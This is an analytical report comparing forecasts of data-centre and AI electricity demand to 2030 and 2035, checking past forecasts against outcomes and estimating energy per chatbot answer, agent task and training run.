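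The IEA published a newer figure in November 2026, a month after ADIPEC published its survey. The agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* puts data centres' electricity use at about 1,000 TWh in 2030, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026). Stenlund explains that this figure comes from a scenario based on policies that governments have already put forward. It is about 5% higher than the earlier forecast of 950 TWh, but both numbers are rounded, so the true difference could be a little larger or smaller. The change is in the direction that most of the executives expected, but it is too small to show that the earlier forecast was badly wrong.

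### Other current forecasts and why they differ

The highest recent forecast comes from BloombergNEF, an energy research company owned by Bloomberg. BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) forecasts that data centres will use 2,354 TWh of electricity in 2035, or 7% of the world total. Bloomberg Philanthropies, a charitable organisation, commissioned the research.

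Rystad Energy expects data centres to make up 4% of world electricity demand in 2035, and total demand to reach 56,000 TWh in 2050. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* reports demand of 28,600 TWh in 2025. If demand grows at a steady rate from 2025 to 2050, it will be about 37,400 TWh in 2035, and the data centres' 4% would be roughly 1,500 TWh.

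JLL, a property services company, forecasts data centre capacity rather than electricity use. It expects worldwide capacity to grow from 103 GW to 200 GW by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten*.

The IEA's 2025 edition projects that US data centres will use around 240 TWh more electricity in 2030 than in 2024, a rise of 130%. This implies an increase from about 185 TWh to about 425 TWh.

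| Forecast | Scope | Year | Level or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, Base Case (2026) | All data centres, world | 2030 | 950 TWh |
| IEA, *World Energy Outlook 2026* | All data centres, world | 2030 | About 1,000 TWh |
| JLL | Data centre capacity, world | 2030 | 200 GW |
| IEA (2025) | All data centres, United States | 2030 | About 425 TWh |
| IEA, four cases (2025) | All data centres, world | 2035 | About 700 to over 1,700 TWh |
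| Rystad Energy | All data centres, world | 2035 | 4% of demand, roughly 1,500 TWh |
| BloombergNEF | All data centres, world | 2035 | 2,354 TWh |

Some of these differences disappear once the units match. JLL's 200 GW would use 1,752 TWh a year if it ran constantly at full power. The IEA's forecast of 950 TWh corresponds to an average draw of about 108 GW, or 54% of JLL's capacity. The IEA's 485 TWh for 2025 is an average of about 55 GW, which is also 54% of JLL's starting capacity of 103 GW. JLL expects data centre capacity to roughly double, the IEA expects the same of electricity use, and the two forecasts are consistent if equipment draws a little over half of its maximum power on average.

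Part of the gap between BloombergNEF's forecast and the IEA's comes from their different starting points. BloombergNEF expects demand to "almost quadruple", so it must start from slightly more than 590 TWh. Quadrupling the IEA's 485 TWh would give only 1,940 TWh. BloombergNEF may start from 2026, when data centres were using more electricity than in 2025, or it may include equipment that the IEA leaves out. The rest of the gap comes from the faster growth that BloombergNEF expects. Even after adjusting for the starting point, BloombergNEF's forecast is above the IEA's Lift-Off Case and far above its Base Case.

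Percentages can exaggerate or hide such differences, because they also depend on the forecast of total world demand. If 2,354 TWh is 7% of world demand, BloombergNEF expects the world to use about 33,600 TWh in 2035, an amount the IEA expects as early as 2030. With a world total of 37,400 TWh, the same data centres would make up 6.3%.

Forecasts also depend on what counts as a data centre. Cryptocurrency miners run buildings full of specialised computers that use a lot of electricity but do no AI work, and a forecast that includes them will be higher. Grid operators often put all large customers in one category, as ERCOT does, so their figures can include miners and factories along with data centres.

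Data centres with on-site power use more electricity than they take from the public grid. The IEA's equipment count includes all the electricity a server uses, whether it comes from the grid or an on-site gas turbine, while a grid operator may forecast only what customers will take from its network. The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States. It also estimates that developers need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than their demand to keep the supply reliable. If the 15 to 27 GW refers to generating capacity, it could serve between 9 and 21 GW of demand that a grid operator's forecast might leave out. AI could then use more electricity than expected while demand on the grid stayed below its forecast.

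Global totals also hide large differences between regions. The IEA expects data centres to account for less than 10% of the growth in world electricity demand up to 2030, but almost half of the growth in the United States. If American data centres used 50 TWh more in 2030 than the IEA expects, data centre demand would be about 5% above the forecast worldwide and about 12% above it in the United States. An American utility executive could reasonably call that a serious underestimate, while a global forecaster might consider the forecast a good one.

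Forecasts diverge more at longer time horizons, so saying that "the forecasts" are too low means less for 2035 than for 2030. The IEA's two recent figures for 2030 differ by about 5%, while forecasts for 2035 range from about 700 TWh in the IEA's Headwinds Case to 2,354 TWh at BloombergNEF.

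## Comparing forecasts with what happened

If forecasters have usually underestimated how much electricity computers would use, the executives have good reason to expect them to do so again. Several forecasts are now old enough to check, beginning with a famous one from 1999.

### The internet and coal in 1999

In May 1999, Forbes published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", an article by its columnist Peter Huber and co-author Mark Mills. They wrote that it took about a pound of coal to create, package, store and move 2 megabytes of data (Mills and Lovins, 1999, *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*). The article summarised a paper claiming that the internet had used 8% of US electricity in 1998 and would use 50% in 2008. Huber and Mills had prepared that paper for the Greening Earth Society, which was funded by the coal-centred Western Fuels Association, according to RMI, an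 energy research institute. Amory Lovins of RMI was one of their main critics.

For the internet to reach half of US electricity use in ten years, as forecast, its use would have had to grow 11.5-fold if all other use had stayed the same. That would have raised total US use by 84%, but US electricity sales rose by only around 15% in that decade.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, found the main mistake within months. In *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues replaced Mills's assumptions about current electricity use with measured data and better assumptions. Some of his figures were more than ten times too high, and correcting them cut his total to about an eighth. The internet's share in 1998 was therefore closer to 1% than 8%.

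Mills repeated his argument to Congress, this time claiming that a wider group of equipment used 13% of US electricity. Jonathan Koomey, who had led the first review, published a point-by-point reply in August 2000. According to the laboratory's *Energy End-Use Forecasting*, he estimated that all office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3%, even including the electricity used to manufacture it. In *Debunking the myth of the Internet as energy hog, again*, Koomey noted that national electricity use grew more slowly between 1996 and 2000, as the internet spread, than in the previous four years, although the economy grew faster.

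Huber and Mills were right that computing would grow very quickly. But they started from a figure that was far too high, and any growth rate would have carried that error forward.

### Why electricity use barely rose in the 2010s

Even careful forecasts made in the 2000s were too high. In a 2007 report to Congress, the Berkeley laboratory estimated that US data centres had used 61 TWh in 2006 and warned that, on current trends, they could use more than 100 TWh by 2011. In 2016 the laboratory estimated that US data centres had used only about 70 TWh in 2014.

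The same thing happened worldwide. Eric Masanet, Koomey and three co-authors estimated in *Science* in 2020 that data centres' electricity use rose only 6% between 2010 and 2018, from 194 TWh to 205 TWh. Over the same period, the number of compute instances grew 6.5-fold, according to Koomey's *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020). A compute instance is a virtual computer running on a physical server, and the number of instances is a rough measure of how many applications data centres host, as AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020) explains.

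Suppose a forecaster in 2010 had correctly predicted the growth in compute instances but assumed that each would keep using the same amount of electricity. The forecast for 2018 would have been about 1,260 TWh, six times the actual figure. Several improvements made the difference:

- **Fuller servers.** Companies used software to run several virtual computers on one machine. The number of servers needed for each workload fell to a fifth, so 6.5 times as many compute instances needed only 30% more servers.
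- **More efficient servers.** The electricity a server used for a given amount of computing fell to about a quarter.
- **More efficient storage.** Storage capacity grew 26-fold, but drives used almost ten times less electricity per terabyte. Storage electricity therefore rose by a factor of roughly 2.6.
- **Less overhead.** The average PUE fell by 25%, partly because companies moved work from small server rooms to large, efficient data centres.

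With PUE down 25% and total electricity use up 6%, the computers themselves must have used about 40% more electricity in 2018 than in 2010. Savings on cooling and other overhead offset most of that increase.

These gains reduced the electricity used per compute instance by about 20% a year. Masanet and his co-authors calculated that existing technology could keep electricity use roughly constant through the next doubling of demand for computing, provided that companies and governments kept pushing for efficiency. They did not predict that this would happen.

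That did not happen. The data tables in the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* put data centres' electricity use at 360 TWh in 2023, about 75% above Masanet's figure for 2018. The IEA uses a method that the Berkeley laboratory developed, so the two figures are reasonably comparable, though their data and assumptions differ.

Some of the savings of the 2010s were hard to repeat. Companies that had already filled their servers could not save more that way, and PUE cannot fall below 1. The world average PUE was 1.38 by 2025, so removing all overhead would have saved only about 28% of data centres' electricity. Companies were also installing large numbers of accelerators.

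Forecasts that assumed the flat period would last then proved too low. In its 2016 report, the Berkeley laboratory projected that US data centres would use about 73 TWh in 2020. In its next report, published in December 2024, it estimated that they had already used 76 TWh in 2018 and that they used 176 TWh in 2023.

### Forecasts made since 2022

The IEA's forecasts from this period are harder to check because the agency has changed what it counts. In January 2024, it forecast that data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies would together use just over 800 TWh in 2026, up from 460 TWh in 2022. Its range was 620 to 1,050 TWh, according to a passage quoted in Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024).

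The 800 TWh forecast for 2026 includes cryptocurrency mining, but the IEA's current estimate of 485 TWh for 2025 does not, so comparing them directly overstates the gap. Mining used about 110 TWh in 2022, as The Verge reported, which leaves 350 TWh for data centres that year. The 2026 forecast for data centres alone would be about 690 TWh if mining still used 110 TWh, or about 635 TWh if mining had grown by half.

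Both numbers still look too high, so the January 2024 forecast was probably an overestimate even after removing cryptocurrency. Data centres would have to use 31% more electricity in 2026 than in 2025 to reach 635 TWh. If their use grows by 17% again, it will be about 567 TWh, which is 11% below the lower number and 18% below the higher one. There is no full-year figure for 2026 yet, but actual use is likely to fall in the lower half of the range.

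The IEA published another version of its forecast in July 2024, this time excluding cryptocurrency. *Data centres' energy demand is increasing finds IEA* (Jones, 2024) reported that data centres had used 1% to 1.3% of the world's electricity in 2022 and could use 1.5% to 3% by 2026. In 2025 they used 485 TWh, about 1.7% of world demand. The forecast range was so wide that almost any plausible outcome would have fallen inside it, so it is a poor test of the forecasters' accuracy.

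The regional forecasts from January 2024 went wrong in different ways. The IEA expected US data centres to go from 200 TWh in 2022 to almost 260 TWh in 2026, and those in the European Union to reach 150 TWh after growing by 50%, according to S&P Global (2024). The agency's newer tables show the following electricity use, in TWh:

| Region | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 154 | 183 | 224 |
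| Europe | 66 | 68 | 72 |
| China | 84 | 102 | 117 |
| World | 360 | 416 | 485 |

The forecast for Europe was much too high. The 72 TWh in 2025 is less than half of the forecast 150 TWh, even though it covers more countries than the European Union. Much of the error was in the starting point. Growth of 50% to 150 TWh implies that the EU used 100 TWh in 2022, but the IEA now estimates that the whole of Europe used only 66 TWh in 2023.

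The IEA's forecast for the United States may turn out almost exactly right, but only because its starting point was too high and its growth rate too low. It started from 200 TWh in 2022, well above the IEA's current estimate for 2023, and expected growth of just 30% over four years, to 260 TWh in 2026. In the IEA's newer figures, electricity use grew by 45% in two years, and another 16% in 2026 would bring it to the forecast level. An executive who had watched only the growth rate would therefore have called the forecast far too low.

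The IEA's annual outlook of October 2024 was much more cautious. It projected that data centres would add roughly 220 TWh to worldwide electricity demand between 2023 and 2030. Latitude Media reported that the agency called all such projections "tentative" because data was sparse, and said growth by 2030 could vary by as much as 170 TWh. The IEA now estimates that data centres added 125 TWh in the first two of those seven years. Unless growth slows sharply, the 2024 outlook will prove much too low.

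In April 2025 the IEA raised its forecast. Its new Base Case had data centres using about 945 TWh in 2030, 585 TWh more than in 2023. That growth was more than two and a half times what the agency had forecast six months earlier. Such a large revision to a leading forecaster's central figure is the best recent evidence for the executives' view.

The Berkeley laboratory's report of December 2024 projected that US data centres would use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028, which requires growth of 13% to 27% a year from its estimate of 176 TWh for 2023. The IEA's estimate for 2023 is lower, at 154 TWh, so growth rates are easier to compare than totals. In the IEA's figures, US data-centre use grew by about 19% in 2024 and 22% in 2025, near the middle of the laboratory's range.

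American grid planners have also raised their forecasts. The forecasts cover all electricity customers, so data centres explain only part of the change. The consultancy Grid Strategies adds up the forecasts that planners file with the federal energy regulator. In 2022, planners expected peak demand to grow by 23 GW over the next five years. A year later they expected 38 GW. By the end of 2024 the five-year figure was 128 GW, including recent updates that the consultancy added.

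The IEA also raised its forecast for US electricity demand. In January 2024 it expected total demand to grow by 1% a year in 2025 and 2026. A year later it expected about 2% a year, which added around 100 TWh to its forecast for 2026, according to the IEA's *Entering the Age of Electricity*. Data centres were one major reason for the change.

An upward revision does not show that the old forecast was wrong or that the new one is right. The planners' higher forecasts rest partly on connection requests, many of which will not lead to completed projects. The larger forecasts are for 2028 and 2029, so nobody can yet say whether the planners were right to add more than 100 GW. The actual figure could fall between the old forecast of 23 GW and the newer one of 128 GW.

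### Growth in 2025 and the growth needed by 2030

Electricity demand grew 17% for all data centres and 50% for AI-focused ones in 2025, according to the latest annual estimates. Both rates far exceed the 3% growth in world electricity demand that the IEA reports for that year and are above the average growth the agency expects in the next five years.

To find the yearly growth rate that a forecast requires, divide the final amount by the starting amount, take the fifth root for five years, and subtract 1. For all data centres, the IEA's forecast requires:

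(950 / 485)^(1/5) − 1 = 14.4% a year

For AI-focused data centres, the expected tripling requires:

3^(1/5) − 1 = 24.6% a year

If all data centres instead kept growing at the 2025 rate, their use in 2030 would be:

485 × 1.17^5 = 1,063 TWh

That is 12% above the forecast of 950 TWh. The difference would be much larger for AI-focused data centres. They used about 140 TWh in 2025, and five more years of 50% growth would multiply that by 7.6, coincidentally also to about 1,060 TWh. AI-focused data centres alone would then use more than the IEA expects all data centres to use together.

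The IEA expects data centres to add more terawatt-hours a year, on average, than they did in 2025, but growth slows in percentage terms because each year's additions are compared with a larger total. The lower forecast rates (14.4% a year, compared with 17% in 2025, and 24.6% for AI-focused data centres, compared with 50%) therefore do not by themselves show that the forecast is too low. Data centres added 69 TWh in 2025 and would need to add an average of 93 TWh a year, about a third more, to reach the forecast 950 TWh. AI-focused data centres added around 47 TWh in 2025 and would need to add about 65 TWh a year.

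The IEA said that growth of 17% in 2025 was in line with its projections. IIR's *AI set to drive doubling of electricity demand from data centres* reported that the IEA's April 2025 forecast had electricity use in AI-focused data centres more than quadrupling by 2030. A rise of 50% in 2025 followed by a tripling would multiply that use by 4.5, which is consistent with that forecast. Because the forecast already included rapid growth in 2025, that growth is not evidence that the forecast is too low.

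A single year's growth rate is uncertain, too. If the IEA's estimate for 2024 was 2% too high and its estimate for 2025 was 2% too low, actual growth was about 21%, and if the errors were reversed, it was about 12%. Electricity use can also jump because several large data centres open in December rather than the following January, but that timing doesn't affect how much they will use in 2030.

Even perfect figures for 2026 would do little to show whether data centres' electricity use is growing by 14.4% or 17% a year. The lower rate would bring it to 555 TWh and the higher to 567 TWh, a difference of only 2%. After two years the gap would be about 5%. Forecasters who are unsure of today's total by several per cent need a few years of data to tell the two rates apart.

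Growth in line with projections is only weak evidence that the forecast is right, because the IEA estimates past electricity use with the same kind of model it uses for the future. If the model assumes that accelerators draw less power than they do, its estimates for 2025 and 2030 will both be too low but still consistent with each other. Figures from the companies provide a better check. The combined electricity use of Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta grew by 20% in 2024, faster than the 16% the IEA estimates for all data centres that year. But large companies can grow faster than average by taking work from smaller ones, and the companies had not published their 2025 figures when the IEA wrote its report.

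### Which way the forecasts were wrong

The table compares earlier forecasts with the best later estimates.

| Forecast | Predicted use | Later estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and Mills, 1999 | Internet: 50% of US electricity in 2008 | About 1% in 1998, not 8% as they assumed | Far too high |
| Berkeley laboratory, 2007 | US data centres: over 100 TWh in 2011 | About 70 TWh in 2014 | Too high |
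| Berkeley laboratory, 2016 | US data centres: about 73 TWh in 2020 | 76 TWh in 2018, 176 TWh in 2023 | Too low |
| IEA, January 2024 | World, with cryptocurrency: just over 800 TWh in 2026 | 485 TWh in 2025, without cryptocurrency | Probably too high |
| IEA, January 2024 | EU data centres: 150 TWh in 2026 | 72 TWh in 2025 for all of Europe | Far too high |
| IEA, January 2024 | US data centres: almost 260 TWh in 2026 | 224 TWh in 2025 | Close so far |
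| IEA, October 2024 | World data centres: about 220 TWh of growth from 2023 to 2030 | 125 TWh of growth by 2025 | Probably too low |
| Berkeley laboratory, 2024 | US data centres: 325 to 580 TWh in 2028 | Growth near the middle of the range | Open |
| IEA, April 2025 | World data centres: about 945 TWh in 2030 | 485 TWh in 2025, as expected | Open |

The errors have run in both directions, and neither predominates. Forecasters tended to overestimate demand when efficiency improved faster than they expected, and to underestimate it when they assumed that a flat period would continue. The three forecasts from January 2024 come from one report, so they should not count as independent failures or successes. The table is also limited to well-known forecasts, and people remember large errors like the one in Forbes better than modest ones.

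The executives' view still deserves to be taken seriously, because forecasters have mostly raised their expectations of growth since 2023, and both underestimates in the table came from expecting too little new demand. However, this does not establish that today's forecasts are too low, because forecasters have already made large corrections.

The IEA's Base Case rose sharply between October 2024 and April 2025 but did not change in the following year. The 2025 edition projected that data centres would use about 945 TWh in 2030, and the data table in the 2026 edition gives the same figure. The text of the 2026 edition rounds it to 950 TWh, and currentclimatedp, in *The IEA Weighs in*, mistook the rounding for a marginal increase.

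The range around the Base Case did narrow. In the 2026 edition, data centres use 1,008 TWh of electricity in 2030 in the Lift-Off case, 868 TWh in High Efficiency and 833 TWh in Headwinds. The highest and lowest cases are 175 TWh apart, compared with about 580 TWh a year earlier. If data centres' electricity use grew at a constant 17% a year, it would exceed all four cases in 2030.

The narrower range also makes the agency's November figure of about 1,000 TWh more important. That figure requires growth of 15.6% a year and is almost as high as April's Lift-Off Case. It comes from a policy-based scenario that is not a direct revision of the Base Case, but by November the IEA was presenting about 1,000 TWh as the result of policies governments had already put forward, whereas in April it had treated that level as the result of unusually strong growth.

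## How much AI will be used, and how much electricity each use takes

Companies buy the servers that the IEA counts because they expect people to use AI. AI's electricity demand therefore depends on the number of uses and the average electricity each one takes.

The number of uses is rising steeply, while the electricity needed for a given task is falling. People are also giving AI more demanding tasks. According to the IEA, generating video, reasoning through a problem or working as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more electricity than a simple text answer.

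### Users and the text they process

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to roughly 1 billion in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), an overview for the research organisation Epoch AI. That growth sounds like a strong reason to expect more electricity demand, but chat takes very little. A short answer uses about 0.34 watt-hours (Wh), or thousandths of a kilowatt-hour, according to Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, a database of published estimates. If all 8 billion people on Earth asked 20 short questions a day, the answers would use

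8 billion × 20 × 0.34 Wh × 365 = 20 TWh a year

This is about 4% of the 465 TWh that the IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use in 2030. An error of a billion in the forecast number of chatbot users would therefore change the electricity forecast only slightly.

The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* points out that such small figures seem hard to reconcile with the totals. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT handled a billion messages a day. Bahi calculates that these would need about 14 megawatts of continuous power, or 0.12 TWh a year. AI-focused data centres used around 140 TWh in 2025, so even ten times as many messages would account for less than 1% of that. The rest goes to heavier tasks, developing new models, and AI that most people never notice, such as the systems that choose advertisements.

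The number of tokens that models process, which are short words or pieces of words, is a better guide to how much AI is used than the number of users. Uber, the ride-hailing company, increased its token use by 450% in a year, according to *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026), but it may have adopted AI faster than most companies.

Token use grows quickly because newer systems include reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, and agents, which call a model repeatedly. On each call, the model has to process the instructions, files and earlier results. In GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, the median request from the coding agent contains 68,000 tokens of context, compared with 750 to 1,050 in ordinary chat, according to *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026).

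Most people do not use AI this way yet. Ostrovsky reports that more than 90% of American AI users rely on free chatbots, which do little reasoning. But a small number of heavy requests can account for most of the electricity. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) simulated AI use at Australian universities and found that the heaviest 10% of requests used about 60% of the electricity. Total use in 2026 was 3.4 times the estimate produced by multiplying the number of visible prompts by a typical figure per query. In a 2030 scenario with heavy use of agents, it was about 15 times the estimate.

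In that scenario, a university with 20,000 students uses 287 megawatt-hours a year for AI in 2030, with a range of 42 to 831, up from 17 in 2026. The 287 megawatt-hours come to only about 14 kilowatt-hours per student. A billion people using AI at that rate would need 14 terawatt-hours a year. The mix of tasks in the simulation is also an assumption.

### Electricity per chatbot answer

Google measured 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant in 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query, but *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that he did not explain how he arrived at the figure or what it included. A Microsoft study, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2026), modelled large commercial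 services and estimated a median of 0.31 Wh.

| Figure | Electricity per answer | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Google, median prompt | 0.24 Wh | Whole servers, idle machines, cooling and other overhead |
| Google, same prompts | 0.10 Wh | Accelerators in active use only |
| OpenAI, average query | 0.34 Wh | Not stated |
| Oviedo and colleagues, median query | 0.31 Wh | Servers, networks, spare capacity and overhead, all modelled |
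| Ostrovsky, 100-word prompt to a free chatbot | About 0.6 Wh | Running the model, plus a share of developing it |

Google's two figures show how much an estimate depends on what researchers count. Of the 132 estimates with an energy value in Bahi's database, only seven include all of the following: the accelerators, the rest of the server, idle machines and the building's overhead. Even so, five estimates for ordinary chatbots agree to within a factor of 1.8, which is close given that different groups used different methods.

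Some estimates are much higher. A 2023 estimate put a ChatGPT request at about 3 Wh, and some researchers who tested models on their own machines reported more than 1 Wh. Oviedo and colleagues found that estimates based on conditions unlike those of a commercial service were 4 to 20 times too high. A commercial service saves electricity by batching, or processing many users' requests together on the same chips.

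According to the study's 2025 preprint, the IEA made the same mistake when it estimated about 1.25 and 2.25 Wh per query for two models. The IEA's Base Case does not depend on these estimates, so they do not inflate it.

### Electricity per agent task

Estimates for agents are much less certain. Bahi gives 150 Wh for one task delegated to a coding agent, 440 times the figure for a short chat answer. The agent figures in the database come from two analysts who multiplied the tokens in their own usage logs by an estimated amount of electricity per token.

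Researchers have also measured agents' electricity use directly. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports that a coding agent used 2,989 kilojoules, or about 830 Wh, for one task from SWE-bench, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs. The machine ran only one agent at a time, so it could not save electricity by processing requests in batches. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), agents on a small local device used a median of 79 Wh per attempt at a power-systems task.

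| Task | Electricity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh (range 1.1–34) | Mostly one modelling study |
| Short video clip | 124 Wh (4.3–944) | Tests of freely downloadable models |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 Wh (60–290) | Token logs, single source |
| One developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 Wh (1,200–5,900) | Two people's token logs |
| Hard maths competition problem | 87 Wh | Metered, no batching |
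| SWE-bench task | 830 Wh | Metered, no batching |
| Power-system task on a local device | 79 Wh (42–102) | Metered, 12 attempts |

Local agents can run for hours without using much electricity. One took 177 minutes to solve a task, but the device drew only about 30 watts on average. Such devices are also outside data centres, so their electricity use would not count towards the IEA's forecast.

An agent's long context is less costly than it looks, too. Of the 68,000 tokens in the median Copilot request, the system had already processed about 63,000 and could reuse the stored results, a technique called caching. One of the analysts in Bahi's database, Simon Couch, estimates that a million tokens take 1,950 Wh if the model writes them, 390 Wh if it reads them for the first time and 39 Wh if it retrieves them from the cache. With those rates, the median Copilot request would use:

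- 2.5 Wh for 63,000 cached tokens
- 2.0 Wh for 5,000 new tokens
- 0.5 Wh for an answer of 247 tokens

The request uses about 5 Wh in total, and would use 27 Wh without caching. However, no AI company has disclosed how much electricity reading from the cache takes. The other analyst, Hausfather, tries values from 1% to 25% of the figure for new text, which would put the request between about 3 and 9 Wh.

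Agents can raise the average even if they remain a tiny share of all requests. Suppose a service handles 1,000 short questions a day at 0.34 Wh each, or 340 Wh in total. If ten of them become agent tasks at 150 Wh each, the total rises to about 1,840 Wh, more than five times as much. The median request still uses 0.34 Wh, so a company could keep publishing the same median while its electricity use multiplied.

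This is probably the best argument that forecasts are too low. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each asked 20 short questions and delegated ten agent tasks a day, the data centres would draw an average of 63 GW, which is about 550 TWh a year. The IEA expects all AI-focused data centres together to use less than that in 2030. But ten tasks a day for a billion people is a very large assumption, and the calculation assumes no improvement in efficiency. If each task needed a quarter as much electricity, the same use would take about 140 TWh a year.

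### How fast efficiency is improving

Newer accelerators do more computing per watt. Nvidia's H100, together with its share of the surrounding equipment, draws 1,453 watts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The newer GB200 draws 2,090 watts but is rated as 2.53 times as fast, so it performs about 1.76 times as many operations per watt. If each new generation takes about two years, the electricity needed for a fixed amount of computing falls by roughly 25% a year. The average across all data centres falls more slowly, because companies keep running their older chips.

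Companies can save more electricity by using smaller models. In one set of tests, the smallest models used about 0.03 Wh per response and the largest used 1.9 Wh, so sending an easy question to one of the smallest models instead of the largest can save about 98% of the electricity. Better training helps by giving small models abilities that once required large ones. Ostrovsky writes that the money and energy needed to run a model at a given level of ability are falling rapidly, but that companies have more than used up the savings on larger, more capable models.

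Software techniques such as batching and caching reduce electricity use further. The combined gains can be large. Google reports that the electricity used by its median text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025.

There are good reasons not to expect every AI service to improve that fast, although AI's electricity demand would soon stop being a problem if they did. A 33-fold fall to 0.24 Wh implies that the median prompt took about 8 Wh in May 2024, so Google seems to have started from an unusually inefficient service. A company can also introduce batching or switch to a smaller model only once. And the median prompt is short, so its electricity use is a poor guide to how much agents or video use.

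AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If all AI work had become 33 times as efficient that year, the amount of work would have had to grow 50-fold to produce that rise. If electricity per unit of work had fallen by 25%, the amount of work would only have had to double. This is further evidence that the average improvement, though unknown, was probably much closer to a 25% reduction than to Google's 33-fold gain.

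### Training a model and running it

Besides training and running the models it releases, an AI company uses computing power for experiments and for models it never releases. At OpenAI and two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs account for less than 25% of spending on computing for research and development, according to Ostrovsky. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, devoted most of its 2025 spending on computing to research and training, Epoch AI reports.

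In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He said outside estimates of the computing used in training had usually been too high. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish said that many recent improvements came from better algorithms rather than more computing power.

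A rough calculation shows how little electricity such a training run takes:

1. An H100 can perform up to 1,979 trillion simple operations a second. If it averages 30% of that, 10^26 operations take about 47 million accelerator-hours.
2. At 1,453 watts each, the accelerators and the equipment around them use 68 million kilowatt-hours.
3. With a PUE of 1.2, the data centre uses 82 million kilowatt-hours, or about 0.08 TWh.

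That is less than 0.1% of the electricity AI-focused data centres used in 2025. If an outsider had estimated four times as many operations for the same run, correcting the error would lower a forecast by only about 0.25 TWh.

The number of operations also predicts electricity use only roughly. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov revised his estimate for some earlier Claude models. He had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations, or the work of about 50,000 H100s. He now assumes less than a third as many operations but still about 25,000 H100s, partly because he thinks Anthropic used more precise arithmetic, which takes the chips longer.

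Kaplan's disclosure therefore does not imply that AI as a whole uses less electricity than the IEA estimates. The IEA counts servers regardless of how companies use them, and a company that needs fewer servers for one training run can use the rest to run experiments or serve customers. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year even though its training runs are modest, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic is also only one company. OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and all the leading developers together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*.

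The disclosure weakens forecasts that assume training runs will keep growing at their past rate. Ostrovsky writes that the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year, and that US AI data centres could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. The trend is a less reliable guide to future demand if better algorithms can replace some of that growth. But McCandlish also expects AI to speed up research into algorithms, and more capable models would attract more use.

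### The rebound effect

When something becomes cheaper to use, people often use more of it, which can cancel some or all of the savings from greater efficiency. Economists call this the rebound effect. Suppose an AI service handles 1 million tasks a day and uses 10 Wh for each, or 10,000 kWh a day. If the electricity per task halves to 5 Wh and the number of tasks triples to 3 million, the service uses 15,000 kWh a day, 50% more.

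This increase alone does not show how strong the rebound was, because that depends on how many tasks customers would have run without the improvement. If they would have stayed at 1 million, greater efficiency raised electricity use by half. If they would have doubled their tasks to 2 million anyway, the old equipment would have used 20,000 kilowatt-hours, so greater efficiency saved 5,000 kilowatt-hours even though it attracted another million tasks.

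The electricity needed per AI task is falling at a rate the IEA calls unprecedented in energy history, but total electricity use keeps rising because AI use has so far grown faster. It is hard to tell how much of that growth happened because AI became cheaper. People also adopted it because it became more capable, and because employers and software companies built it into products they already used.

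Uber's price per token halved in the same year that its token use grew to 5.5 times the earlier amount. If the electricity per token also halved, Uber's AI use consumed 2.75 times as much electricity as before. However, prices can fall because of competition as well as efficiency, and Uber's staff may have started using agents for reasons unrelated to price.

Uber also used up its annual AI budget within months, according to *Energy per Successful Goal*. Budgets limit the rebound because a company that spends a fixed amount on AI can buy only twice as many tokens when the price per token halves. If the electricity per token also halves, the company's total electricity use for AI stays the same. AI's electricity use will keep rising despite such savings only if customers keep spending more.

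### What would make the base case too low or too high

In the IEA's Base Case, electricity use in AI-focused data centres triples between 2025 and 2030, growing by about 25% a year. How much AI work that electricity can support depends on how quickly efficiency improves. In the table, "work" means computing tasks of constant difficulty, so replacing a chat answer with an agent task counts as more work.

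| Yearly fall in electricity per unit of work | Yearly growth in work that triples electricity use by 2030 | Total growth in work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 5-fold |
| 25% | 66% | 13-fold |
| 40% | 108% | 39-fold |
| 50% | 149% | 96-fold |

If AI work doubles every year and the electricity needed for each unit of work falls by 25% a year, for example, total electricity use will grow by 50% a year, as it did in 2025. The Base Case will then be too low. If the electricity needed for each unit falls by 40% a year instead, total use will grow by only 20% a year, and the Base Case will be slightly too high.

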